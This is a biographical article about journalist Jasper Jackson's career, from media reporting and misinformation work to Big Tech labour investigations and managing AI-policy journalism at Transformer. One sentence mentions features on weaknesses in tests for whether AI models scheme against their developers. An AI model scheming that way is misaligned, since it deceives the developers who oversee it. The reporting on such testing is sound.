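# Jasper Jackson: from media reporting to editing AI policy journalism at Transformer

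## Who is Jasper Jackson, and what did they do before reporting on technology companies?

Jasper Jackson is a journalist and editor based in London. Since September 2025, Jackson has been managing editor of Transformer, a publication on the power and politics of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to radically reshape society. Before that, Jackson was technology editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London non-profit newsroom. Earlier in their career, Jackson covered the news business, how it makes money, and what happens to it when readers and advertisers move online.

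The fullest list of Jackson's previous jobs, in Ahmed's (2022) *Bureau of Investigative Journalism appoints Jackson its tech editor*, is only a few lines long and gives no dates. Transformer's staff page lists only three former employers (the Bureau, the New Statesman and the Guardian), and Jackson lists the same three on Bluesky. The years therefore have to come from bylines and from quotations that give Jackson's job title.

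| Post | Organisation | Documented | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master's degree in investigative journalism | City University London | Degree only | Years of study |
| Journalist, editor and chief analyst | Briefing Media | Job titles only | Start and end |
| Assistant media editor | The Guardian | In post June 2016 | Start and end |
| Digital editor | New Statesman | In post March to July 2018 | Start and end |
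| Media columnist, latterly freelance | New Statesman | Columns from November 2019 to July 2020 | When Jackson went freelance; end |
| Special projects editor | First Draft | In post November 2020 | Start and end |
| Technology editor | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Appointment announced January 2022 | End |
| Managing editor | Transformer | From September 2025; current post | None |

### Education and Briefing Media

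Jackson has a master's degree in investigative journalism from City University London, but Ahmed does not say when Jackson earned it or whether it came before Jackson's first job. Jackson's early career included work at Briefing Media, a London company, as a journalist, an editor and chief analyst. The last title suggests that Jackson interpreted an industry as well as reporting on it, which would fit Jackson's later work, but this is only an inference from the title.

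### The Guardian

Jackson was assistant media editor at the Guardian. The clearest glimpse of Jackson's daily reporting from these years comes from a later column on the phone-hacking scandal, *As phone hacking haunts the Sun, will its woes prove fatal?* (Jackson, 2020). Journalists at Rupert Murdoch's Sunday tabloid, the News of the World, had listened to people's voicemail, and Jackson recalled covering the civil cases "as a media reporter", without naming the employer. Lawyers for the claimants repeatedly introduced evidence that they said implicated people at the Sun, the News of the World's sister paper. By Jackson's account, the publisher's lawyers wanted above all to keep the scandal away from the Sun, and they settled every case before trial. The company has always maintained that the hacking went no further than the News of the World.

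In June 2016, Jackson was the first guest speaker at a journalism summer school run by Polis at the London School of Economics. According to Valerie Spina, a student there who wrote up the talk, Jackson argued that the biggest problem in journalism was the huge pressure to be fast.

Jackson's argument started with newspapers' finances. Fewer people were buying papers, so advertisers were going elsewhere, and some papers had lost 16% of their advertising revenue in a single year. Online audiences were growing (the Guardian's site had about 9 million viewers a day), but a print display advert still earned much more than a view on a website. Publishers had hoped that big online advertisers would close the gap, but they had not. Because each page view earned so little, newsrooms that relied on them needed a great many, and publishing quickly was one way to get them. "Google is nicer to you if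 you're fast," Jackson told the students. Some outlets had responded by taking less care over facts and competing for clicks. Jackson argued that fact-checking had to remain a priority if journalists wanted the public to go on trusting them.

Jackson thought Facebook made things worse, more because of a loss of control than because of speed. Readers did not always notice who had produced a story because of the way Facebook designed its posts. Instant Articles promised to load much faster on phones but gave journalists less control over their work. Jackson also worried about Facebook's new live video, which might be the next big thing but went out unedited. Newspaper journalists with no broadcasting background would have to work out what their responsibilities were.

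All this comes from a student's summary, so the emphasis may be partly Spina's, but the economic part of the diagnosis was well founded. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook and Google to Take 71 Per Cent of UK Display Ad* (2016) reported a December 2016 forecast from OC&C Strategy Consultants. Facebook and Google already took 53% of Britain's £4bn online display advertising market, and OC&C expected them to take 71%, or £4.1bn, by 2020. On those figures, the market would grow by more than £1.7bn in four years, but the amount left for everyone else, including news publishers, would fall from about £1.9bn to £1.7bn.

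Jackson reached roughly that conclusion at the LSE, calling advertising "just too insecure" to rely on. Guardian journalists were trying to learn what readers wanted and to let them contribute to the journalism, hoping that a direct relationship would also bring in revenue. The paper had good reason to look for other sources of revenue, since its annual loss peaked at £57m in 2015/16, as Jackson (2020) reported in *Why the Guardian is cutting back its most popular edition*.

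### The New Statesman paywall

By March 2018 Jackson was digital editor of the New Statesman, a progressive weekly magazine of politics and culture, and was helping to introduce one of those alternatives. The magazine had already tested whether readers would pay in May 2016, when it offered a version of the site with fewer adverts in return for donations and received thousands. It now planned a metered paywall, which lets visitors read a few articles free before they have to give an email address and, eventually, pay.

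Accounts of the paywall's terms differ. Kakar (2018), in *New Statesman to start charging for website access with metered paywall launch*, reported that readers would get three free articles a month, register to read a fourth, and then pay £120 a year for the web alone or £144 with the print magazine. Digiday's *The UK's New Statesman is putting up a paywall* put the limits at three articles a week before registration and five before payment. The terms at launch were close to Kakar's. When the paywall went live in July, deputy editor Helen Lewis told readers they would get three free visits a month, and a fourth article if they registered. Existing print subscribers could add full digital access for as little as 50p a week. Lewis (2018), in *Why the New Statesman has launched a paywall*, told readers that display advertising alone could not cover the cost of the journalism.

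Registration let the magazine charge advertisers more, because it knew something about the readers they were reaching. The magazine could also see which articles led visitors to register and which led registered readers to pay. Three people worked on that data. Jackson described the plan to Digiday as "a data-led approach combined with editorial intuition". Culture and lifestyle pieces would bring in people who did not know the magazine, and something more substantial, such as a long profile of the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg, might turn them into subscribers.

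The main extra benefit for subscribers was NS Instant, a digital edition that came out on Wednesday evenings, before the print magazine reached newsagents. They also got a podcast on the history of Britain's prime ministers, a weekly newsletter, early access to other podcasts, and events. Jackson told Kakar that the magazine would use digital distribution to get its journalism "faster to our most loyal readers", while asking those who got the most out of it to pay. Two years earlier, Jackson had said that speed was wearing journalism down. Offering faster delivery to subscribers is compatible with that view, because sending out a finished magazine a day early doesn't pressure anyone to skip the checking.

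Media Voices, a podcast about the media business, interviewed Jackson in *The New Statesman's digital editor Jasper Jackson on paywall strategy* (2018), released on 2 July 2018, the week of the launch. Jackson discussed what had led the magazine to charge, how the team chose these digital-only extras to attract subscribers, and what the spread of paywalls showed about the state of the news media. The episode is the latest dated evidence that Jackson was digital editor.

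It is hard to say whether the strategy worked, because the publisher would not give Digiday a target for digital subscribers and accounts of the starting figure differ. Kakar gave 34,974 combined print and digital subscribers for 2017, while Digiday gave 15,000 in print and 2,000 paying digital ones, though both cited the same circulation auditor. Outside experts were cautious about the approach. Nic Newman, who edits the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report, told Digiday that the shift towards reader payment was real but "a slow grind". Digiday cited the report's finding that just 6% of people in Britain had paid for content. Douglas McCabe of Enders Analysis, a research firm, saw a flaw in the meter, since a reader with a ration of free articles may leave one unread in case a better one turns up later in the week. That is a problem for a magazine whose plan depends on turning casual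 visitors into regular ones.

### Media columns

Jackson later became a freelance media columnist for the New Statesman. The start date is not recorded, but the dated columns run from November 2019 to July 2020, and several return to the economics discussed in the LSE talk.

In *Coronavirus has made news essential*, published on 24 March 2020, Jackson wrote that demand for news was soaring while the companies that supplied it were in danger, because much of their money still came from printed papers. Free commuter papers were in trouble once commuters stayed at home. The Evening Standard had cut its distribution by a third, and City AM had stopped printing and asked all its staff to take a 50% pay cut. Paid newspapers depended on older readers, who were isolating. A recession would then hit advertising, and Jackson did not expect the money to come back. After the 2008 financial crisis, much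 of the advertising that had left print went to digital platforms, particularly Facebook and Google, and stayed there. Jackson saw a small reason for optimism in the chance for publishers who already charged online to show readers why they were worth paying for.

By July the Guardian was cutting 180 jobs and scrapping four Saturday supplements. Some people on the left said the paper had brought this on itself by driving readers away with its coverage of Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader until that year. Jackson disagreed after checking the sales figures, which showed that circulation had been falling before Corbyn became leader and kept falling at no discernibly different rate afterwards. The comparison is rough, with only 18 months of figures from before Corbyn's leadership, and it doesn't rule out that some readers cancelled in anger. But a boycott large enough to cause 180 job cuts should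 have shown up in the figures. Jackson instead attributed the cuts to the pandemic, which had knocked £25m out of the year's budget at a paper already weakened by the long decline of print.

Jackson similarly thought that the changes affecting all newspapers had hurt the Sun's sales more than the phone-hacking scandal had. The paper's daily sale had fallen from four million in the mid-1990s to 1.25 million. Its readers were somewhat younger than the Daily Mail's and quicker to stop buying a paper, and the celebrities it had relied on for stories could now reach their fans directly on social media. The scandal was still expensive for the Sun's parent company, which lost £68m in the year to July 2019, including £54m in legal fees and damages over phone hacking.

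When Rupert Murdoch's company began hiring BBC presenters for a new station, Jackson (2020) accepted in *The arrival of Times Radio is as much about politics as media* that the internet had made it easier for newspapers to move into audio, but thought the political setting mattered more. Boris Johnson's government had a comfortable majority and was briefing journalists that it would scrap the licence fee that funds the BBC. But Jackson thought the public was too fond of the BBC for a direct attack, so its opponents would have to weaken it gradually, and each familiar presenter who left for a rival would help them.

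Jackson's other recurring subject was online falsehood, which came closest to reporting on technology companies. During the first televised debate of the 2019 election campaign, the Conservative Party renamed its press office's Twitter account "FactCheckUK". Jackson responded that week with *Separating fact from falsehood is harder than ever*, a column that the magazine's website misdates to 2012. Jackson called Twitter's promise to act against any further attempts to mislead "woefully inadequate", but conceded that the account might have fooled very few people. Jackson saw a larger harm in voters no longer sharing any picture of what was going on. In the same fortnight, a BBC programme had broadcast faked videos of Johnson and Corbyn endorsing each other to warn viewers about deepfakes, fabricated videos of people doing or saying things they never did. Jackson thought this backfired because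 almost nobody was making political deepfakes, and the programme had both put fakes into circulation and given viewers a reason to doubt real footage.

Jackson's December 2019 essay, *F is for Fake News*, dealt with the companies directly. Jackson wrote that Google, Twitter and Facebook had supplied the platforms that carried false stories, the algorithms that spread them and, in some cases, the business models that made lying profitable. But Jackson traced the root of the problem to humanity's difficulty in moving from a world where a few gatekeepers controlled scarce information to one where anybody can publish to everybody. A company can change its algorithms and advertising, or a government can make it do so, but if the trouble is that anyone can now publish, much of it would remain even if Facebook were well run. Jackson did not choose between the two explanations, and ended by admitting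 that society was a long way from knowing how to cope.

Jackson's column was mainly about the media rather than technology. Jackson's author archive at the magazine lists nine pieces, on subjects such as newspapers, Downing Street's handling of journalists, the election and the decline of smoking. The pieces often mention the platforms, but usually as the place where advertising had gone or where lies spread. Jackson was not yet writing about how the companies themselves worked.

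### First Draft

By November 2020, Jackson was special projects editor at First Draft, an organisation that helped journalists identify and check false or misleading material online. Jackson ran its London operation during that month's US presidential election and described the work in an interview the following week.

First Draft had set up a private Twitter account in September to act as a newswire on misinformation, and admitted only journalists it trusted. It kept the account private because a public post saying that a rumour of ballot stuffing might or might not be true helps to spread the rumour, while a journalist who knows that risk can use the same warning to start checking. On election day, staff in the Asia-Pacific region searched for early signs of trouble and handed over a document at 7am. Jackson's team in Europe followed up those leads, made its own sweep of social media and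 updated the account until colleagues in the United States came online.

The searches used long lists of accounts that had spread falsehoods before and combinations of keywords, some written for particular states. Jackson explained that the first person to post a misleading picture was rarely famous, but the people who amplified it were often familiar. Judging a claim was harder than finding it. For example, when a machine cannot read a ballot, staff may copy it onto a fresh one under close observation, but footage of election workers filling in ballots circulated and looked like fraud. To be sure that such copying was allowed, a journalist had to know the local rules or ask an official who did.

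Much of what First Draft saw was real footage with a false description. Deepfakes were not the main problem, just as they had not been in Britain a year earlier. Jackson was more worried about TikTok, because First Draft had no good tools for searching it. Jackson was surprised that the older platforms had acted quickly against false claims after years of talk that the problem was insurmountable, but thought research was still needed on whether their measures had worked or had only sent people to other sites.

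## What did Jackson investigate at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism?

On 11 January 2022, Ahmed reported that the Bureau had hired Jackson as technology editor to head its Big Tech project. Jackson, who at First Draft had tracked what people posted on the platforms, would now investigate the companies that ran them. Over the next three years, much of the project's work was about the low-paid people who check posts for those companies and train their AI.

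### How the Big Tech project worked

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism set up its Big Tech team to investigate the largest technology companies and "the systems built around them", according to its *Why we're investigating*. The team wanted to avoid repeating other outlets' reporting and preferred industry-wide problems. In practice, the "systems" were often outsourcing firms that supply the technology companies with workers.

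Niamh McIntyre reported most of the stories described below, and Rosie Bradbury shared the byline on two of them in 2022. Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, funded the work for at least its first two years and had no say in editorial decisions. For larger investigations, the Bureau usually partnered with an outlet such as TIME, the Observer or the Guardian, whose journalists often did some of the reporting.

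Jackson co-wrote an investigation of Facebook in Ethiopia and an article on how the team had uncovered a surveillance story, and wrote a comment piece on moderators in Ghana. Jackson also edited other people's investigations of TikTok's moderators, Amazon's cameras and Moscow's facial recognition. The Bureau lists reporters and editors separately at the foot of a story, so Jackson's role is usually clear, but an editor's credit doesn't show who had the idea for a story or how much the editor changed.

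### Facebook and ethnic violence in Ethiopia

The Ethiopia story came out in February 2022, during the country's civil war. Facebook's owner, Meta, already knew that posts on the platform were feeding ethnic tensions. Jackson, Kassa and Townsend (2022), in *Facebook 'lets vigilantes in Ethiopia incite ethnic killing'*, reported that Meta was still letting people use it to incite violence. The Bureau and the Observer had analysed content on Facebook and tracked down relatives of the dead, who linked posts there to the killings. A senior figure in Ethiopia's media accused the company of "standing by and watching the country fall apart".

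Meta rejected the claims. Its policy director for the region, Mercy Ndegwa, said the company had spent more than two years adding staff with local expertise and getting better at catching hateful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya.

Meta could have done all that and still had far too few moderators. In November 2021, the South African outlet The Continent used documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen to report that the company had roughly one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. Crisis Group, which studies armed conflict, cites that figure and a more specific finding by the Bureau and the Observer that harmful posts were still visible months after Meta claimed to have removed them. It is fairly easy to check whether a post is still visible, but much harder to prove that it caused a killing, even when the victim's family is sure it did.

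### TikTok's moderators in Colombia

In October 2022 the project covered the moderators who remove such material. For the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022), McIntyre, Bradbury and TIME's Billy Perrigo interviewed nine current and former TikTok moderators in Colombia. All nine spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or hurting their chances of finding new ones.

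Their employer was Teleperformance, a Paris-based outsourcing company with more than 42,000 workers in the country. Some TikTok moderators there earned as little as £235 a month, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. Several had to review 900 to 1,000 videos a day, and one said this left about 15 seconds for each. Missing a target or coming back late from a break could cost them a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. The videos included murder, cannibalism and child abuse. One woman who asked for psychological support heard nothing for two months, and then company staff told her to try the Colombian health system. Another of the nine thought Teleperformance cared about its workers' mental health. The reporters also had court records showing that the company's lawyers had tried to have a union's registration cancelled.

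TikTok and Teleperformance did not answer the detailed allegations, but both issued statements saying they were committed to their workers' wellbeing.

Within weeks of the story, in November, Colombia's labour ministry began investigating Teleperformance, TIME reported. The following April the company signed an agreement that guaranteed its 40,000 Colombian workers the right to form a union and let organisers into their workplaces, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Teleperformance signs 'historic agreement' allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023). A class action launched in June accused Teleperformance of misleading investors about working conditions and relied substantially on the moderators' story, according to the Bureau's *Class action suit launched over Teleperformance working conditions* (2023). The journalists were probably not solely responsible for the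 union agreement, because talks between the union and the company had made some progress in the weeks before publication. But the government investigation must have made it harder for the company to abandon the talks.

The TikTok story also briefly covered AI. When moderators mark a video for removal, they record which rule it breaks, and the platform can use those records to train software to spot similar videos. Roi Carthy, an executive at the moderation company L1ght, said software had not already taken over the job because analysing video takes a lot of computing power, and AI could not compete on cost with people earning $1.80 an hour.

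### The people behind Amazon's cameras

The team's next big investigation, *The eyes of Amazon*, was mainly about AI. It came out on 21 November 2022, nine days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and is the earliest AI-centred story known to credit Jackson, who was again the editor. McIntyre and Bradbury worked with the technology site The Verge to investigate who was helping Amazon's software monitor the company's warehouses.

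In some of those warehouses, cameras film workers as they put products on shelves. Software tries to identify where each item has gone using computer vision, a kind of machine learning that finds patterns in images. Amazon said the software succeeded 95% of the time. In the remaining cases, the system sends a clip to a reviewer in India or Costa Rica, who decides whether the worker shelved the product and where. The reviewer's answer keeps the stock records accurate and helps improve the software.

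The reporters interviewed 33 current and former Amazon employees, 21 of them video reviewers. Reviewers could watch up to 8,000 videos a day, and some earned as little as £212 a month. They described headaches, eye pain and worsening eyesight. A former reviewer passed on an internal document ranking 25 colleagues by their average time per video. The fastest averaged 5.7 seconds and the slowest 13, and the bottom four names were in red. Of nine workers on the filmed side who spoke to the reporters, only one knew that footage from their station could go to another country for checking.

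Amazon's spokesman, Steve Kelly, said the journalists had "selected a handful of anecdotes to paint a misleading picture". The 33 interviews cannot show how typical these experiences were, though the leaked ranking is good evidence that Amazon measured reviewers' speed closely. Kelly also said the cameras were only for tracking stock, and that Amazon did not use information from them to coach workers on breaches of its shelving rules. Two former reviewers said they could report such breaches, and a former supervisor in California described error reports, many generated by the camera system, that included photographs of the breaches. The Bureau later amended the article to make clear that Amazon's marketing did not claim its Amazon Go shops were entirely unstaffed.

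### Training facial recognition for Moscow

The team's next major AI investigation, published in March 2024, covered the same kind of labour, but the consequences for the people on camera were much more serious. McIntyre had been looking into online gig workers, who do small tasks such as labelling photos, often for a few pennies each. Many used Toloka, a platform owned by the Dutch arm of the Russian technology company Yandex.

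Gig workers have no shared workplace, so they swap advice online. An account published by the Pulitzer Center, whose AI Accountability Network supported the investigation, describes searching for "Toloka" on YouTube, Reddit and Facebook to find these groups. Some workers had posted screenshots or video tutorials. These could reveal the client because Toloka displayed the name of the company that had ordered each task, as Jackson and McIntyre explained in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How we found our gig work surveillance scoop* (2024). Two names stood out, NTechLab and Tevian. Both supplied Moscow's public surveillance system, which constantly compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

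The Bureau of Investigative Journalism produced the main story, *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024), with two European newsrooms, Follow the Money and Paper Trail Media. Jackson edited it, and McIntyre and four others reported it. The reporters found workers in India, Turkey, Pakistan and Bangladesh who had done tasks for one or both companies. Some tasks involved drawing boxes around human bodies or describing what a person in a clip was doing. Others required photographs of the worker's own face. One offered $0.50 for five photos from people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage, because facial recognition generally performs worse on faces that aren't white.

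The EU had imposed sanctions on NTechLab and Tevian in July 2023 for their part in repressing protesters. The Russian human rights group OVD-Info said surveillance systems had since helped the authorities identify and detain at least 19 people who had commemorated Alexei Navalny, the opposition leader who died in prison in February 2024. The reporters could not connect any worker's boxes to a specific arrest, but they showed that people were improving these companies' software without knowing what it was for.

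They had less evidence that the work continued after the sanctions. Two recordings of one NTechLab task appeared on YouTube in September 2023, and one briefly showed news headlines from the 4th of that month. A worker posted a screenshot of a Tevian task in December, but it could have been old. Toloka replied that both companies had contracts with its Russian subsidiary, that they had ordered very little during the transition to a separate Russian platform, and that none of its Swiss, EU or US entities had ever served them or taken their money. The sanctions apply to companies in the EU, so a breach would depend on which part of the group had dealt with NTechLab and Tevian. The Bureau raised the question of whether there had been a breach but did not settle it. Yandex's Russian arm confirmed that it was still working with NTechLab. NTechLab had told Reuters in 2023 that the Moscow metro no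 longer used its software, but would not comment on the rest of the city.

The investigation later served as a model for other reporters. The Global Investigative Journalism Network used the Toloka story to open its guide *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, which was based on a panel at its 2025 conference.

### Generative AI and the harms the team covered

Two months after the Moscow investigation, McIntyre wrote a more general article about training data, which Jackson also edited. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How your data ends up in AI training sets* (2024) started with a Toloka clip of a man slipping on ice in Moscow, which a worker in Pakistan had uploaded to YouTube. The man was hard to recognise, but McIntyre used a reverse image search to match the playground behind him to one in a news report, and found some possible locations for it. Another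 frame showed a legible licence plate, and someone with more time or worse intentions might have identified the man.

The article then turned to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Companies such as OpenAI had already used most of the public internet to train their models and were looking for more data. Some were paying for data from Tumblr and Photobucket, and brokers were selling specialised collections, including pictures of protest crowds and recordings of phone calls. McIntyre pointed readers to a guide on opting out of AI training, but warned that companies had probably already taken anything readers had posted.

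In all these stories, AI that companies or governments were already using harmed workers' health and pay, privacy or political freedom. None discusses what might happen if AI became far more capable, or whether people could keep control of it. Santosh, an Indian worker who had done tasks for NTechLab, called the technology "a great risk for the entire world", but he was worried about how companies might use the data.

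### Ghana and Jackson's departure

In 2022, Carthy thought software was too expensive to replace cheap labour. In 2024, TikTok told the Bureau that automated systems were removing 80% of the content that broke its rules, and by November that year more than 100 of its safety jobs in Britain were at risk. McIntyre described this change in the relationship between moderators and AI in the Bureau's *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025), which drew on the team's conversations with around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries.

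After workers at Sama, Meta's contractor in Kenya, took legal action over their treatment, Meta moved its African content moderation to Teleperformance, a contractor in Ghana. Meta kept the new contractor and location secret until the Bureau and the Guardian revealed them on 27 April 2025. Moderators said they could not tell even their families whom they worked for. Lawyers who visited them said the conditions were the worst they had seen in six years of working with moderators.

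Jackson's comment piece for the Bureau, *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025), appeared the same day. Teleperformance said it had a wellbeing programme and that base pay in Ghana was more than double the minimum wage. Meta said its contracts required counselling and pay above the local industry standard. Jackson had seen similar statements after the revelations in Kenya and Colombia, and wrote that such promises were "worth very little". McIntyre put the base wage in Ghana at £65 a month, which is consistent with Teleperformance's claim if the legal minimum is below £32.50 a month.

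Jackson argued that few people would use social media without moderators, so moderators' work helps make the companies so profitable. Jackson concluded that the companies had a duty to pay and protect moderators properly, and that users should press them to do it. This judgement was firmer than in Jackson's 2019 essay on fake news, which left open how far the platforms were to blame. But it was also easier to make, because a company has much more control over its contractors than over what billions of people post.

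Jackson was still the Bureau's Big Tech editor when McIntyre's article came out on 9 May 2025. The date Jackson left is not public, but Jackson had started at Transformer by September.

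## What does Jackson do at Transformer, and what have they said about AI?

Transformer began as a weekly summary of AI news that Shakeel Hashim, a former Economist journalist, emailed privately to hundreds of people in the field for about a year. In May 2024 Hashim made it a free public newsletter for policymakers, with a focus on AI safety. In the introductory post, Hashim promised accuracy but not neutrality, called the newsletter "unashamedly opinionated" and argued that AI was a very big deal and needed regulation.

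In September 2025 Hashim announced on Transformer that the newsletter would become a publication with a staff. It would keep its weekly briefing, publish many more reported features, and add a section for outside opinion. Jackson joined as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and had written for Vox and Wired, became a reporter, and Jamie Condliffe, previously of the New York Times, took charge of the opinion section. Freelancers wrote the first features, which covered ways of tracking smuggled AI chips, AI's environmental impact, and weaknesses in the tests for whether AI models scheme against their developers.

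By April 2026 Transformer had more than 11,000 subscribers and four journalists, according to its *We're hiring a Head of Audience*. It had grown particularly in Washington and wanted at least 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year. Oliver Kemp, formerly audience editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, took the job. The team now also includes Hashim, Jackson, Ford, Condliffe and Veronica Irwin, the senior policy reporter.

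### Jackson's job

Hashim leads the newsroom and sets its strategy, while Jackson runs daily operations and edits work by staff and freelancers. Jackson also manages the senior policy reporter, who covers the White House, Congress, state governments and the industry's lobbying. Transformer's *We're hiring a policy reporter*, published in November 2025, listed Jackson and Hashim as the final interviewers for that post. Irwin, who previously covered cryptocurrency policy, now holds the post. The head of audience reports to Hashim, so Jackson is mainly responsible for the journalism.

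Jackson edited an article by Duncan Weldon, "History suggests the AI backlash will fail", published in November 2025. It considers what past resistance to new technology suggests about AI, with examples ranging from Venetian monks to 19th-century textile workers. Jackson (2025) wrote on the social network Bluesky that they had enjoyed editing it, but didn't say whether they agreed with Weldon.

An editor at Transformer also has to apply its rules. Before publication, reporters must put any criticism to the people or companies being criticized, and they don't let sources approve quotations or read drafts. Freelancers have to tell their editor about possible conflicts of interest, and the editor may then add a disclosure to the article. Staff can use AI tools for research, drafting and editing, but anything the tools produce must go through the same fact-checking and editing as other work.

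### Transformer's views and funding

Transformer's official position is that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is on the cusp of developing transformative AI, and a chance that the technology could pose risks to society as a whole. It gives no probability or date, but considers the chances over the coming decades large enough to take seriously. Beyond that, it calls for "deep uncertainty" and encourages staff and contributors, who "do not agree on everything", to publish their own views.

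The official position is therefore a poor guide to what Jackson personally expects. The disagreement probably has limits, though. When Transformer advertised for a policy reporter, it listed being "sympathetic to Transformer's core mission and views" as one sign of a good fit, although applicants didn't have to meet every item.

Most of Transformer's money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a philanthropic organisation that has also funded a lot of research and advocacy on AI safety. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit with several other funders, publishes Transformer. Hashim, Transformer's editor, is also on Tarbell's leadership team.

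Transformer promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that funders play no part in choosing stories and do not review or influence their content. Journalists must disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship, and its staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in funds focused on AI. Someone whose spouse works for an AI company cannot report directly on that company.

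Hashim followed the disclosure rule in the week of the relaunch. In Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do*, Hashim wrote about a bill that would let companies apply for exemptions from federal rules, and quoted criticism of it from Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Hashim thought Kleinman was overstating the problem but broadly right, and told readers that the institute gave money to Transformer's publisher.

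Hashim had already acknowledged the main objection to this kind of funding when launching the newsletter. Open Philanthropy was then helping to fund the Tarbell fellowship that supported Hashim's work, and Hashim wrote that neither organisation had any editorial control, "but the potential for bias is there". Hashim also disclosed having advised many AI safety organisations on communications and worked as head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

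Rules against interference only partly address that objection, because a funder has no need to interfere with a publication that already shares its belief that advanced AI may be dangerous. Disclosure helps readers judge a particular article, but it doesn't show them which stories nobody thought to commission. The rule also covers only the funders and their employees, and does not mention other organisations the funders support.

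But Transformer has also published articles that don't obviously suit a funder worried about AI. An October 2025 article was headlined "AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped — for now at least", and Weldon's article is unlikely to have encouraged people campaigning against AI. Transformer also carries no advertising, so it doesn't depend on the companies it covers. The Bureau's Big Tech project similarly relied on a foundation.

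### Britain's AI ministers

Jackson writes less often than they edit. An early signed item, about British politics, appeared in the same September 2025 briefing as Hashim's analysis of the Cruz bill. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang were due to accompany Donald Trump on a state visit to Britain and announce an AI infrastructure deal. Nvidia would supply chips, OpenAI its technology and the British government the energy. Jackson wrote that the government hoped AI would raise productivity and help close its budget shortfall.

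Liz Kendall had just replaced Peter Kyle as technology secretary in a reshuffle. Jackson thought Kendall seemed "slightly less immediately concerned about AI" than Kyle, based on an answer in parliament. When asked why the government had not legislated against catastrophic harms from AI, Kendall had talked about the technology's "huge opportunities" and promised that people would be protected too. One answer is weak evidence, since new ministers often repeat the government's standard wording.

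Jackson expected the detailed work to fall to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister under Kendall. Narayan had been a civil servant and a venture capital investor, and "by all accounts takes AI capabilities and risks very seriously". A Welsh political insider told Jackson that Narayan was "sensible". Transformer's profile of Narayan, *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*, was similarly positive. Leo Ringer, an investor and former government adviser, said in it that ministers can take a long time to learn their brief, but the profile suggested that Narayan would not.

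In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made Narayan Britain's first dedicated Minister for AI, with a place in the Cabinet, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Narayan told the Financial Times that the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate AI's "material risks" to jobs, national security and economic sovereignty. That is a firmer commitment to regulation than Kendall's answer, but it does not clearly cover the catastrophic harms Kendall was asked about.

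### Comments on generated video and Trump's supporters

Jackson's comments on Bluesky are shorter and less formal. In October 2025 Altman said the only known way to help society cope with realistic AI-generated video was to let the world experience it. Jackson replied that there was "literally already" a relatively decent example of mitigation in SynthID, the invisible watermark Google was using for its video model Veo 3. Jackson thought something similar would probably be quite easy to implement.

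Watermarking is only a partial remedy. A watermark can help a platform or journalist identify a video as AI-generated only if they have a tool to detect it, and it doesn't help with videos from models that don't add one. Even so, the suggestion contradicted Altman's claim that there was only one way forward. It also fits Jackson's earlier work at First Draft, which included checking whether footage was genuine.

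Later that month, Jackson wrote about an article by Nicky Woolf on Trump supporters whose worries about AI safety were causing trouble for the president's friendly relationship with technology companies. Jackson found it "so fascinating" that "MAGA types" had begun breaking with Trump over AI, but did not say whether they were right.

### The AI bubble

Jackson gave more detailed views in Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026*, published on 2 January 2026. Hashim, Jackson and Ford each signed three predictions. Jackson's first was that the AI bubble would deflate or burst. "I hate to agree with Ed Zitron," Jackson wrote of the prominent AI industry critic, adding that they didn't agree with Zitron on most questions about AI.

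OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $830bn, roughly 40 times its annualised revenue, and was far from profitable. Investors could justify such prices if they expected AI to transform the economy. Jackson did not rule that out, but doubted it would happen quickly enough to satisfy investors who wanted returns over the next few years. The consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2tn in combined annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power they were expected to need, and would fall $800bn short.

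Jackson also saw signs that investors were becoming nervous. The cost of insuring against a default by Oracle, which was building data centres for AI companies, was at its highest since 2009. Oracle and Nvidia increasingly relied on very few customers, some with weak finances. But Jackson distinguished the share prices from the technology, and called progress in AI "both impressive and terrifying".

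The second prediction was that a crash would hurt people far beyond Silicon Valley. Technology companies had moved more than $120bn of data-centre spending off their balance sheets through separate companies financed by Wall Street firms. Some lenders were also starting to bundle AI debt and sell it to outside investors, including pension funds, so if the loans went bad, the losses could reach people who had never invested in a technology company. Lenders had spread the risk of bad mortgages in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis. Jackson did not think that crisis was about to repeat itself, because the data centres were real assets, the risk was visible and nobody was pretending the debt was as safe as government bonds.

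Hashim made nearly the opposite prediction about valuations in the same article. Hashim was impressed by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and expected AI's economic effects to become visible during 2026 and the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI to keep soaring. A commenter pointed out the contradiction. Both editors could still be right if valuations rose for a while and then collapsed.

Hashim's prediction has done better so far. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* at the end of October that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public after taking $16.3bn in revenue in the first half of the year, more than 14 times as much as in the same period of 2025. This makes Jackson's doubt that revenue would grow fast enough look weaker. But Anthropic also recorded a net loss of $80.7bn for those six months, so it is still unclear whether investors will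 get their money back.

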